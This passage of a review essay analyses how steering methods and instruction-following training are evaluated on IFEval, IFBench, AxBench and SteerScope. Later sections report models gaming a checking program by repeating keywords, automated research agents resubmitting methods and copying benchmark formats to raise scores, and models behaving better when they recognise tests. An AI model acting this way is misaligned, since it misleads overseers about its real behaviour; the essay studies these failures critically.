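PSR trained on activations beats prompting in all five comparisons on traits and AxBench but loses all four on IFEval. PSR trained on responses does better than the activation-trained version on IFEval but worse almost everywhere else. Taking the better version in each row makes PSR appear to match or beat prompting on most of the table, which no single version does. Choosing a version for each kind of behaviour is reasonable, provided the choice is based on separate data.

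Heyman and Vandeputte attribute the IFEval result to the method's limits. For several constraints, training barely reduced the mismatch between the steered activations and those produced by the prompt, which suggests that one direction per layer cannot reproduce the instruction's effect. Varying the steering strength by token also doesn't always determine performance. On Mistral-7B, a constant vector at every layer scored 69.2% on IFEval, higher than prompting and both PSR versions in the table.

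PSR's AxBench result is notable because prompting had ranked first in the comparisons by Wu, Arora and colleagues, by Jørgensen and Hansen, and by Xenos and colleagues. PSR overtakes prompting, though only narrowly on the larger model, and it produces the concept better but answers the question less well. On Gemma-2-2B, the concept grade rises from 0.719 under prompting to 1.064 under PSR, while relevance falls from 1.760 to 1.427. Concept was the lowest of prompting's three grades, and a harmonic mean increases most when the lowest grade improves. Both changes are smaller on Gemma-2-9B, where concept rises from 1.055 to 1.202 and relevance falls from 1.858 to 1.743.

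### Constraints that contain a number

Five of IFEval's format constraints need an argument, such as how many sections to write or which phrase to end on. A single vector for "multiple sections" averages over requests for two, three and four sections, so it has no way to convey which number a particular user wants. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore also report results without those five types. The PSR figures here are for the version trained on responses, at every layer:

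| Model | Prompting, all constraints | PSR, all constraints | Prompting, no arguments | PSR, no arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 67.6 | 78.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 67.8 | 77.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 61.1 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 71.9 | 85.4 | 78.1 |

On the reduced test, PSR wins on three models instead of one. This test is a fair way to find out where the method works, and Heyman and Vandeputte report both sets of results. Using it as the main result would be misleading, though, because it leaves out common requests such as asking for three bullet points. On Gemma-2-9B, PSR still trails prompting by seven points, and its text is less coherent (82.6 against 93.9 out of 100).

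Leaving the instruction in the prompt solves the problem of numbers, since the prompt can supply the "three" while the vector reinforces the format. With all constraints included, single-layer PSR on top of a written instruction scores between 83.2% and 93.1%, which is 7 to 24 points more than the instruction alone. Coherence drops by up to 6 points. These gains are far larger than those of the 2024 vectors, but they are still in-domain. Heyman and Vandeputte used IFEval's checking program both to discard failed responses from the training data and to score the test. Any kind of reply that the program wrongly accepts can therefore enter the training set and later be marked correct in the test, although a filter for incoherent text reduces this risk. It would also help to know how much of the gain a user could get by simply stating the instruction twice.

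The paper's main table incorrectly lists 87.0% on Gemma-2-2B for a constant all-layer vector combined with the instruction, which would be the best result in that column. That row duplicates the one for the reduced set of constraints. The full results in the appendix give 82.3%, below PSR's 86.4%.

### A method that works on any instruction

A steering vector built for one instruction, such as "no commas", cannot help with a constraint that nobody anticipated. Kang and Kim avoid this limit with DIRECTER, which strengthens whatever instruction the prompt contains. It multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100 and checks the effect before each new token. It accepts the steered model's top choice only if the unsteered model assigns that token at least half the probability of its own top choice. For example, if the unsteered model's top choice is "The" at 0.40, the threshold is 0.20,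 so steering can switch the output to a quotation mark at 0.25 but not to a token at 0.10. When a token fails, DIRECTER steers half as many layers and tries again. If nothing passes, it uses the unsteered prediction.

IFEval is closer to a held-out test here because the method learns nothing from its constraints. Kang and Kim also use the same multiplier and threshold on every benchmark. But when they varied the threshold on IFEval, performance peaked at about 0.5, the value they use, so the benchmark may have influenced their choice. Any influence probably mattered little, because every threshold they tried beat the unsteered model.

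On Llama-3.1-8B, DIRECTER raises IFEval accuracy from 77.5% to 81.8%. The gain is 3.2 points on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 2 points on larger Qwen models, and 0.3 points on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Kang and Kim report an average improvement of 6.5 points across seven measures from three benchmarks. Two-thirds of that improvement comes from two measures, correct formatting on maths problems (79.2% to 99.1%) and a long-context test with several documents (40.9 to 51.7).

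Kang and Kim ran IFEval on their rewritten prompts, which list the constraints after the task. The unsteered model scores 78.3% on the original prompts and 77.5% on the rewritten ones, so the rewriting did not make the test easier overall. The size of DIRECTER's gain depends on the baseline. Its score on the rewritten prompts is 4.3 points above the unsteered model's score on the same prompts, but 3.5 points above the unsteered model's score on the originals. Many individual prompts could still have become easier or harder, because such changes can cancel out in the average.

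These results are even harder to compare with published IFEval scores because Kang and Kim average strict and loose scoring, while many papers report only strict accuracy. Kang and Kim's comparisons between methods remain sound because all the methods received the same rewritten prompts.

Kang and Kim then varied the prompt layout in four templates, placing the constraints before or after the task and changing the framing sentences. The average over the templates was close to the main result, which suggests the gain doesn't depend on where the constraints appear, though an average could hide one bad layout. All four templates also separate the task from the constraints, which users seldom do. Kang and Kim say that DIRECTER still helps when a simple detector has to find the instructions, which is a more realistic test.

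In a control experiment, Kang and Kim scaled the keys of random prompt tokens instead of the instruction's, and accuracy was 79.2% ± 1.1 points. That is 1.7 points above the unsteered model, or about 40% of DIRECTER's gain. They take this as reassurance that steering the wrong words does no harm. But part of DIRECTER's gain could also come from disturbing the model at all, rather than from scaling the instruction's keys, and a comparison with the unsteered model alone can't separate the two effects.

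### Settings chosen on IFEval, damage found elsewhere

The rival methods in Kang and Kim's experiments give the clearest case of a target benchmark hiding a cost. PASTA, an earlier method, lowers the model's attention to everything outside the instruction. Kang and Kim chose its strength for the best IFEval score and kept it for the other benchmarks. On IFEval, PASTA then raised the share of prompts with every constraint met from 73.5% to 76.5%. They also gave the model grade-school maths problems with an instruction to answer in JSON:

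| Method | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| PASTA, tuned on IFEval | 98.9 | 62.7 |
| DIRECTER | 99.1 | 86.9 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 98.9 | 87.1 |

PASTA fixed the format but lowered answer accuracy by 20 points. IFEval could not have measured this drop because it doesn't check whether answers are correct. PASTA might do better with its full procedure, since Kang and Kim used about ten examples to choose which parts of the model to steer, and up to a thousand are recommended.

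In the last row, worked examples in the prompt did as well as DIRECTER on both measures, without changing the activations. They did worse than DIRECTER on IFEval and on the long-context tests. But a paper that reported only the maths problems and left out this baseline would have made steering look necessary.

### IFEval as a check for damage

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses IFEval only to look for side effects. Its method, V-Steer, is meant to make a model follow the operator's system prompt when the user's message contradicts it, for example when one asks for English and the other for French. V-Steer changes the stored "values" of tokens, which hold the content that attention passes to later tokens. It multiplies the values of the system prompt's instruction by 3.5 and those of the conflicting user text by 0.25, but only in the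 parts of the attention mechanism where the user's text has more influence on the first word of the reply. On a benchmark of such conflicts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt 6.8% of the time without steering and 83.5% with it.

Ordinary benchmarks have no conflicting text to locate. For the side-effect tests, Zeng and colleagues therefore used a cruder variant, V-Simple, which boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message. The milder setting in this table multiplies the user's text by 0.75 instead of 0.25:

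| Measure (Llama-3.1-8B) | Unsteered | V-Simple, default | V-Simple, milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the system prompt in a conflict | 6.8 | 82.9 | 60.6 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) | 66.1 | 57.6 | 64.2 |
| IFEval, strict | 82.4 | 80.1 | – |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 69.6 | 67.7 | – |

At the default strength, the model loses 2.3 points on IFEval and 8.5 on MMLU. Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so the model has lost about a fifth of its original margin above chance. On IFEval alone, the loss would have looked minor, probably because a reply can follow a formatting instruction, such as writing in all lowercase, even when its facts are wrong. The opposite pattern is just as possible for a method that disrupts formatting but not knowledge, so neither benchmark can replace the other.

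The milder setting lowers MMLU by 1.9 points, to 64.2, and raises compliance to 60.6%. The default setting raises compliance by another 22 points but lowers MMLU by another 6.6. The boost alone, without suppression, also gives an MMLU of 64.2, with 42.5% compliance, so the first step of suppression appears not to reduce MMLU. Zeng and colleagues give no IFEval result for the milder setting. The IFEval loss is probably smaller than 2.3 points, but that is a guess.

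These results may overstate the damage from V-Steer itself, because V-Simple suppresses the message that contains the question. A fairer test of normal use is a prompt whose system and user messages agree, where an ideal method would change nothing. V-Steer lowered the average score on such prompts from 55.6 to 53.6. Most tasks moved by about three points or less in either direction, but two safety tasks lost 8.6 and 7.5 points. At extreme strengths, Zeng and colleagues also saw safety scores rise artificially because the output had degenerated into nonsense, which counts as safe on a benchmark that checks only for leaked secrets.

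### Whether the answer still addresses the question

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, personas such as pirates and vegans, famous people, formatting habits and misaligned behaviours such as deception. They built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour, tried steering factors from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 grade topical relevance directly.

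Bas and Novak found that steered answers averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance, while prompting two models for the same behaviours scored 78.6 and 82.4. Steered answers were also less coherent, scoring 49.3 against about 88 for prompting. Bas and Novak conclude that steered models often ignore the user's question and focus entirely on the behaviour.

The size of that gap is uncertain. The 44.0 is reported as an average across all trials, and relevance approached zero at the largest steering factors. If the average includes those runs, it covers many settings, most of them unusable, and doesn't represent a steered model that anyone would deploy. Most target behaviours peaked at low to moderate factors, so a sensible operator would stop well before relevance collapsed. However, relevance declined steadily as steering strength increased, with no range of factors that left it intact. The comparison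 also omits the plain model's relevance, so it can't show how much prompting itself reduces relevance.

Heyman and Vandeputte's AxBench grades suggest that such a large loss is avoidable. On Gemma-2-9B, PSR kept 94% of prompting's relevance grade, whereas Bas and Novak's steering score of 44.0 is 56% of the lower of their two prompting scores. The judges, scales and behaviours all differ, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable. Part of the difference could arise because PSR adds little at most tokens, while a simple vector is added at equal strength to every token.

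Bas and Novak also found that how steering compares with prompting depends on the target. Steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same Llama model for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but far lower for public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Among the formatting habits, steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than prompting on capital letters.

MT-Bench's follow-up questions could catch a failure that all of these tests miss: a steered model might answer the first question well but lose track of the conversation on the second. However, some judges prefer longer answers, so if a steering vector makes the model wordier, the extra length could raise its scores and obscure some of the damage.

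### Designing a held-out test

Testing on unseen constraint types can check for overfitting to IFEval, but it suits only some methods. DIRECTER and V-Steer work on whatever instruction they receive, so a benchmark with different constraints, such as IFBench, is a fair test of them. The vectors of Stolfo and colleagues and PSR's learned directions each serve one constraint, so testing a no-comma vector on JSON output would be uninformative. For those methods, researchers can instead hold out new phrasings of the constraint, queries from outside IFEval, combinations of constraints, or numbers that never occurred in training. They can also hold out constraint types when they choose the method's general settings, as Heyman and Vandeputte did with personality traits.

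The settings fixed before a held-out test have to include whether to steer at all. If researchers switch off vectors after seeing that they lower held-out scores, the average held-out score can hardly fall below the unsteered one.

The steered model needs to be compared with the unsteered model, both with and without the written instruction, because accidental compliance alone accounts for about ten points on IFEval's format prompts. Scaling random tokens, as Kang and Kim did, separates the effect of emphasising the instruction from the effect of disturbing the model in any way.

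In tests of whether steering damages a model, the prompting baseline helps separate the effect of steering from the effect of the behaviour itself. Suppose steering a model to talk like a pirate lowers its IFEval score from 80% to 74%. If a prompt that produces equally strong pirate speech lowers the score to 73%, the loss comes from the pirate speech, and steering is no worse than prompting as a way to produce it. If the prompt lowers the score only to 79%, five of the six points lost are due to steering. Matching the strength of the behaviour matters because weaker pirate speech interferes less with following instructions.

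## Alignment training tested on unseen constraints and tasks

A steering vector usually targets one constraint, but training could teach a model to check its answers against requests in general, so constraint types absent from training are a fair test of a trained model. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, set a precedent by splitting its benchmarks into a development set, which guided the team's choices, and an unseen set for the final evaluation. The unseen set shows how much of a gain came from fitting those choices to the development benchmarks.

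### What IFBench holds out

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built IFBench to test whether models that do well on IFEval have learned only its 25 constraint types or the general skill of following constraints. They wrote 58 new types, some based on what users said they had tried with models. One requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. They attached these constraints to 300 user requests from unpublished chatbot logs, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. Programs score the answers, as in IFEval.

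In 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit IFEval's constraints. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because they deliberately included difficult constraints in IFBench. For example, keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions is harder than avoiding commas for someone who has practised neither.

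Their results for Tülu 3 are also hard to explain by overfitting alone. Between supervised fine-tuning and the finished 8-billion-parameter model, the IFEval score rose 9.6 points, from 72.8 to 82.4, and the IFBench score rose 8.2 points, from 20.7 to 28.9, though IFBench remained much harder. Experiments that keep the test fixed and change the training give better evidence of what a model has learned.

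### Training with a checking program

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program where earlier methods used people's preferences. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each answer with the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

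The model generates 16 answers per prompt. If four pass and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing answer an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all 16 fail, none differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. When a prompt has several constraints, the reward is a weighted sum over them, so an answer that meets only some of them still earns part of the reward.

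The training prompts combine ordinary requests with IFEval's constraint types and 29 new ones, called IFTrain, none of which are in IFBench. After this training, IFEval is an in-domain test, while IFBench tests unseen constraint types. IFBench does not test unseen skills, though, because the team that wrote both IFTrain and IFBench designed IFTrain to strengthen copying, counting and formatting, which IFBench also tests.

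One of the starting models had already gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The last two columns give the share of the original failures that training removed:

| Starting model | IFEval | IFBench | IFEval failures removed | IFBench failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 | 59% | 26% |
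| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 | 57% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 → 74.5 | 16.7 → 44.6 | 33% | 33% |

Measured in points, the whole gain carried over to new constraint types, with retention of 1.7 for Tülu, 1.0 for Qwen and 2.2 for OLMo. But Tülu had only 18.9 points left to gain on IFEval, compared with 74.5 on IFBench. Measured by the share of failures removed, training helped Tülu and Qwen more than twice as much on the constraints they had practised as on new ones. The models did learn something general, since an improvement of 15 to 28 points on new constraint types is hard to explain otherwise, but they gained further from practice on specific types.

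IFEval scores can be a poor guide to performance on unseen constraints. With the same starting Tülu model and the same prompts, GRPO reached 89.7 on IFEval and further DPO reached 79.7. On IFBench, GRPO's lead shrank from ten points to about one (30.6 versus 29.3). The final GRPO model in the table scored less than three points higher than this GRPO run on IFEval, but 14 points higher on IFBench.

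### Number, range and combination

In one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues trained on all 29 IFTrain constraint types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 from IFEval. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, while IFBench scores changed much less. Much of the gain from the added types was therefore specific to them.

Training on prompts that combine several constraints improved results on both IFEval and IFBench. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two, possibly because a model can't satisfy six constraints at once by relying on a stock answer for each.

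They also changed the numbers inside a constraint. A model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Training on a separate range like this gave consistently lower IFEval scores than training on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as training on the test range, and often better. Unlike a single steering vector, a trained model can respond to the number in the request, but it still handles values it saw in training better.

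Leaving whole categories of constraints out of training is a stronger test, but its results are harder to interpret. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores most, while removing letter case or format made little difference. Skill with case and format may transfer from other constraints, or the model may have had less to learn, because it began with 94.2% on format and 82.9% on case, compared with 79.3% on keywords and 68.6% on length. The experiment would be more informative on a model that starts out equally poor at all four.

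Scores also depend on the conversation format used in training. In a second version of IFBench, the model answers a request and then rewrites its answer to meet a constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 34.7% on the single-turn version after training only on such rewriting tasks, 45.9% after single-turn training, and 54.8% after training on a mixture of the two.

### Meeting the constraint and missing the question

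RLVR rewards any response that its verification program accepts. In one reported example, a maths problem about the price of flowers also requires certain keywords, a minimum length and highlighted sections. The trained model keeps repeating the keywords in bold and never solves the problem.

The damage extends to requests without constraints. On AlpacaEval 2, the Tülu model's score fell by more than a third, from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm to other benchmarks as slight, which is fair for grade-school maths (84.3 to 83.2) and MMLU's knowledge questions (68.7 to 66.4) but not for AlpacaEval.

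They also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts, but showed it the prompts without their constraints. It rated the model's answers lower after RLVR than before. This test is less convincing than AlpacaEval because it penalises compliance itself. If a user wants each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, even the best answer will look strange to a judge that isn't shown the constraint.

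To correct the problem, the team added a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. With V as the program's reward and S as the reward model's score, the new reward is:

- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or lower
- V if V is 0 or lower

An answer that passes one constraint earns 2 if it also reads well and 0.5 if it doesn't. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, close to where it started, but the IFBench score was only 30, so the gain on unseen constraints fell from 19.1 points to 4.5. The IFEval gain fell less, from 11.1 to 5.0. The two runs also differed in other settings, such as the number of answers per prompt, so the new reward may not account for the whole difference. If it does, most of the improvement on IFBench depended on letting the model neglect the request.

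### How IFBench became a training target

By 2026, researchers were training models on data made for IFBench. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* trains one set of models on 2,000 prompts in what the researchers call IFBench's training split, and another on 433 of IFEval's 541 prompts. The remaining 108 serve as an in-domain test.

The method changes one constraint at a time and builds preference pairs from answers to the old and new versions. For example, "at most 100 words" might become "at most 150 words", which allows every old answer and some new ones, or "more than 200 words", which allows none of the old ones. A stronger model, DeepSeek v3.1, writes the sample answers. The following table gives the share of prompts with every constraint met, after DPO:

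| Model and training data | IFEval | IFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 71.2 | 26.5 | 50.9 |
| Trained on IFEval | 90.7 | 32.0 | 55.4 |
| Trained on IFBench's training split | 82.2 | 34.9 | 57.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 80.6 | 22.5 | 51.5 |
| Trained on IFEval | 88.0 | 36.4 | 55.1 |
| Trained on IFBench's training split | 88.7 | 34.4 | 57.2 |

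For Qwen, training on IFEval raised the score by 19.5 points on new IFEval prompts, 5.5 on IFBench and 4.5 on FollowBench, so the gains on the other two benchmarks were about a quarter as large. FollowBench differs more from IFEval than IFBench does, because it uses a judge instead of a checking program. Llama gained more on IFBench (13.9 points) than on IFEval (7.4). The method appears to generalise far better on Llama than on Qwen partly because of Llama's higher starting score on IFEval.

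The IFEval-trained Qwen model ranks first on the paper's overall average, at 62.4 against 60.9, although it trails on both IFBench and FollowBench. The average includes IFEval itself and a test made with the paper's own method of changing constraints. The same problem is clearer with rejection sampling, a simpler way of making preference pairs, which raised Qwen's average from 52.8 to 53.4 while lowering its scores on IFBench from 26.5 to 24.8 and on FollowBench from 50.9 to 46.2.

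Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, no longer treat IFBench as out of domain for models trained on IFTrain, because in their view IFTrain mimics its constraints. That is a stricter standard than Pyatkin and colleagues used, since the constraint types do differ. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on IFTrain and on their own data, LIFT-Train. The changes are in percentage points:

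| Benchmark | Untrained | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | −0.8 | +0.3 |

AdvancedIF and ComplexBench use instructions written by people and check content as well as form. IFTrain produces a large gain on IFBench but no such gain on either of these benchmarks. LIFT-Train doesn't lower either score, which Goldstein and colleagues consider an advantage, but almost none of its 39.9-point gain carries over. Changes of about a point may be noise. Neither training dataset clearly improved instruction following outside its own style of task.

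The IFTrain run also repeated the failure in the flower example. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of the answers scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words, and some contained little more than the required words. With LIFT-Train, no high-scoring answer was that short. This is expected, since its tasks ask for whole documents, but its reward also covers the document's content, so a string of keywords would earn very little.

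### Constraints on one part of a response

IFEval and IFBench check each constraint against the entire response. In LIFT-Bench's 784 tasks, a model drafts a document from an outline, and most constraints apply to single sections. For instance, the history section of a document about ice hockey has to be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. Programs check constraints like these, while a language model judges whether the section covers the required content.

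The models rank differently on tasks with an outline than on "flat" tasks, where every constraint applies to the whole text. GPT-5.5 averages 0.96 out of 1 on outline tasks, the highest of the nine main models, but scores 0.71 on flat tasks and comes fifth. GPT-5 nano improves from 0.59 on outline tasks to 0.71 on flat ones. The number of constraints doesn't explain the frontier models' lower scores on flat tasks, since nearly all the models that Goldstein and colleagues compared did worse on them even when both kinds of task had at most ten constraints.

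Contradictory constraints may explain some of it. The program that generates the tasks doesn't check whether a task's constraints conflict, and conflicts are more likely when the constraints all apply to the same text. The judge also accepted 45 of 78 answers that human annotators had rejected, so scores on the judged constraints are probably too high.

### What a smaller training set can lose

IFEval can serve as the held-out test when the training has another purpose. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* selects the 10% of training examples that most help a model answer related questions when included in its prompt. A judge preferred models trained on this 10% over models trained on the full set more often than the reverse, by a margin of 17% to 31% of prompts across two models and two datasets.

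On IFEval, the full dataset did better than the smaller one in all four cases, by about 2 to 6.5 points. The researchers attribute this to instruction following depending more on coverage than on the quality of each example. This is plausible for rare constraints. If one example in 500 asks for JSON, a set of 50,000 contains about 100 such examples and a random tenth of it only about ten. But every model went through its data three times, so the full-data models also had ten times as many training updates. Training on the smaller set for longer would separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, this is not benchmark optimisation in the narrow sense, because nobody tuned the selection to the judge's prompts.

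### Held-out benchmarks for safety training

Programs can rarely check safety behaviour completely, so researchers can instead hold out an entire benchmark for the failure they are trying to reduce. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) did this for ten failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). The version on Anthropic's research blog has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

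AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. They read the literature, proposed training methods, trained a small model for about 30 minutes at a time and received scores on three to five benchmarks. Their briefing named these benchmarks but showed no test examples, and it never mentioned the held-out one. The agents maximised a composite built from the share of the safety gap closed on each benchmark:

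closed = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

The composite is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gaps on three benchmarks has an arithmetic mean of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.4. As with AxBench's harmonic mean, one zero makes the composite zero, so a method can't score well by fitting a single test.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks they optimised. On the held-out benchmarks, the highest-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. If each comparison were a coin toss, ten out of ten would happen about once in 1,000 tries, so it is unlikely that the gains came only from fitting the visible benchmarks. But this count doesn't measure how much of the gain carried over, because a method that kept a tenth of its gain would count as a success just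 like one that kept nine tenths.

When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judge considered novel, these methods matched or beat the others on the visible benchmarks but transferred differently. In Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor plays out adversarial conversations with the model, a novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. The benchmark score did not predict either difference.

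Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmark only to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen method with Petri and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In the Petri audits, the chosen method did better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. The ten-out-of-ten result uses whichever method ranked first on the visible benchmarks, so it doesn't come from this selection.

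The test examples were hidden, but the agents could still fit to them in some ways because they received a score after each attempt. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and in ten it built training data that copied a benchmark's format. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure. Repeated scoring also biases the comparison with people. The agents beat one-shot proposals from 28 safety researchers, but as Chen and colleagues point out, the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

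The check for side effects was lenient. A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval on MMLU, grade-school maths or IFEval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 questions and accuracy around 60%, each interval extends about seven points either way, so a method that lost ten points would pass, although a larger test set could detect the loss.

For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and the agents used activation steering to produce cleaner examples of those answers. This is less demanding than steering a deployed model, because the vector has to work only on the prompts that generate the training data. Whether the behaviour generalises then depends on the training.

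### When the model recognises the test

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI agents could produce convincing research containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. A held-out benchmark catches such an error only if the model behaves the same way on the benchmark as it would in use. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and it may recognise this even when the questions are new.

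Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations it takes to be real and 2% of those it takes to be tests. Before training, it recognises 30% of the test scenarios as tests, so the measured misbehaviour rate is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6%. If training raises recognition to 90% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 3.8%. The model would look almost four times as safe on any benchmark it recognises equally well, even though its behaviour in real use would not have changed.

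Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their experiment on a much more capable model by rejecting any method that made the model more aware of being evaluated or more likely to refuse harmless requests. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had missed most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best method used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 optimised the Petri score directly, so Petri was no longer a held-out test, and the result is weaker evidence of generalisation than the experiments on small models.

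The rule on awareness would also miss training that teaches a model to behave better whenever it recognises a test, without making it recognise tests more often. In the example above, recognition would stay at 30% while misbehaviour in recognised tests fell from 2% to zero. That effect is small, but it would be large for a model that recognises most tests and initially misbehaves in many of them. Reporting misbehaviour separately for scenarios the model takes to be real would help to detect this, provided researchers can tell which scenarios those are.

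## Suites that measure many side effects at once

A held-out benchmark can reveal only the kinds of damage it tests for. IFEval did not detect the harm that one steering method did to maths, and it understated the harm that another did to general knowledge. Some researchers therefore run many different tests on each steered model. Their conclusions depend more on how they combine the results as the number of tests grows.

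### Fifteen measures and 23 methods

Yang and colleagues released SteerScope, the newest of these suites, in October 2026. It compares 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Four are baselines that do not edit activations directly: two kinds of prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. The other 19 include difference of means, SAE features, RePS, PSR and two networks that take a written description of the concept as input. HyperSteer turns the description into a steering vector, and FLAS moves the activations towards the concept in several small steps.

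| Aspect | Measures |
|---|---|
| Target effect | Concept grade on AlpacaEval instructions |
| Language quality | Fluency grade |
| Capabilities | Instruction relevance, IFEval (strict), MMLU, easy maths problems, and SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks |
| Safety and reliability | Successful jailbreaks, refusals of harmless requests, two measures of social bias, TruthfulQA |
| Other conditions | Retention in other languages, gain kept with less training data, variation between training samples |

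The overall score is the same harmonic mean as in AxBench and doesn't include IFEval. The tests that need more resources cover 50 concepts, and the others cover 500.

The training data are cleaner than AxBench's because one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote both answers in each pair in response to the same instruction. A steering vector is therefore less likely to capture differences in author or topic.

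PSR at every layer beats prompt steering on the overall score. For English prompts, it gains 0.947 over the unsteered small model, compared with 0.844 for prompt steering, and 1.180 over the unsteered larger model, compared with 1.028. Heyman and Vandeputte reported the same ranking when they introduced PSR, so the ranking has now held with new training data and a different writer for the steering prompts.

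At the steering factor with the best overall score, PSR raises the concept grade by 1.20 points on the small model and worsens the eleven side-effect measures by an average of 11% of their ranges. On the larger model, the figures are 1.30 points and 12%. On both models, every activation method with a stronger target effect than prompt steering also has a larger average side effect. Yang and colleagues checked this at every factor they tried, so the extra damage does not come only from setting PSR's factor too high.

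Prompting is not better for every purpose. PSR gets more of the concept into the text, and someone who needs the concept in nearly every answer might accept its worse side effects.

By a rough estimate, nearly nine tenths of PSR's net damage on the larger model falls outside AxBench's three grades. The eleven changes on that model average 0.12 and add up to 1.32. In English, PSR's relevance grade falls by 0.198 and its fluency grade by 0.104. Both grades use a two-point scale, so together these drops contribute about 0.15 to the total. The estimate is rough because the two grades come from a smaller set of concepts than the average does.

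PSR's lead also depends on having enough training data. With 24 examples per concept instead of 144, it gains 0.628 on the small model and 0.914 on the larger one. Prompt steering, which needs no examples, gains 0.785 and 1.062 on the same tests. PSR's results also depend on which examples are used. On the small model, its gain for a given concept typically varies by 0.12 between samples of 24. The difference of means varies by only 0.04, but it also has little effect, with an average gain of 0.03 in that test.

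### The average of eleven changes

To put the side effects on one scale, Yang and colleagues compute for each measure:

change = (unsteered score − steered score) ÷ range of the scale

They reverse the sign for measures where lower is better, such as successful jailbreaks, then take the plain average of the eleven changes. Positive values mean damage and negative values mean improvement.

Improvements can therefore cancel harms. Suppose a vector makes a model more compliant, so that its refusal rate on harmless requests falls by 20 percentage points but the success rate of jailbreaks rises by 20. These changes of −0.20 and +0.20 add nothing to the average. Goyal and Daumé found this kind of trade-off when they steered against over-refusal, and reporting only the average would hide it.

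Weak steering with certain methods slightly raised the small model's MMLU accuracy. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, the gains disappeared or became losses, which suggests that the gains came from the particular concept rather than from any small disturbance.

Averaging also obscures a large failure on a single measure. If maths accuracy drops by 55 points and the other ten measures don't change, the average is 0.05, the same as if all eleven had dropped by five points, though few users would consider the two models equally damaged.

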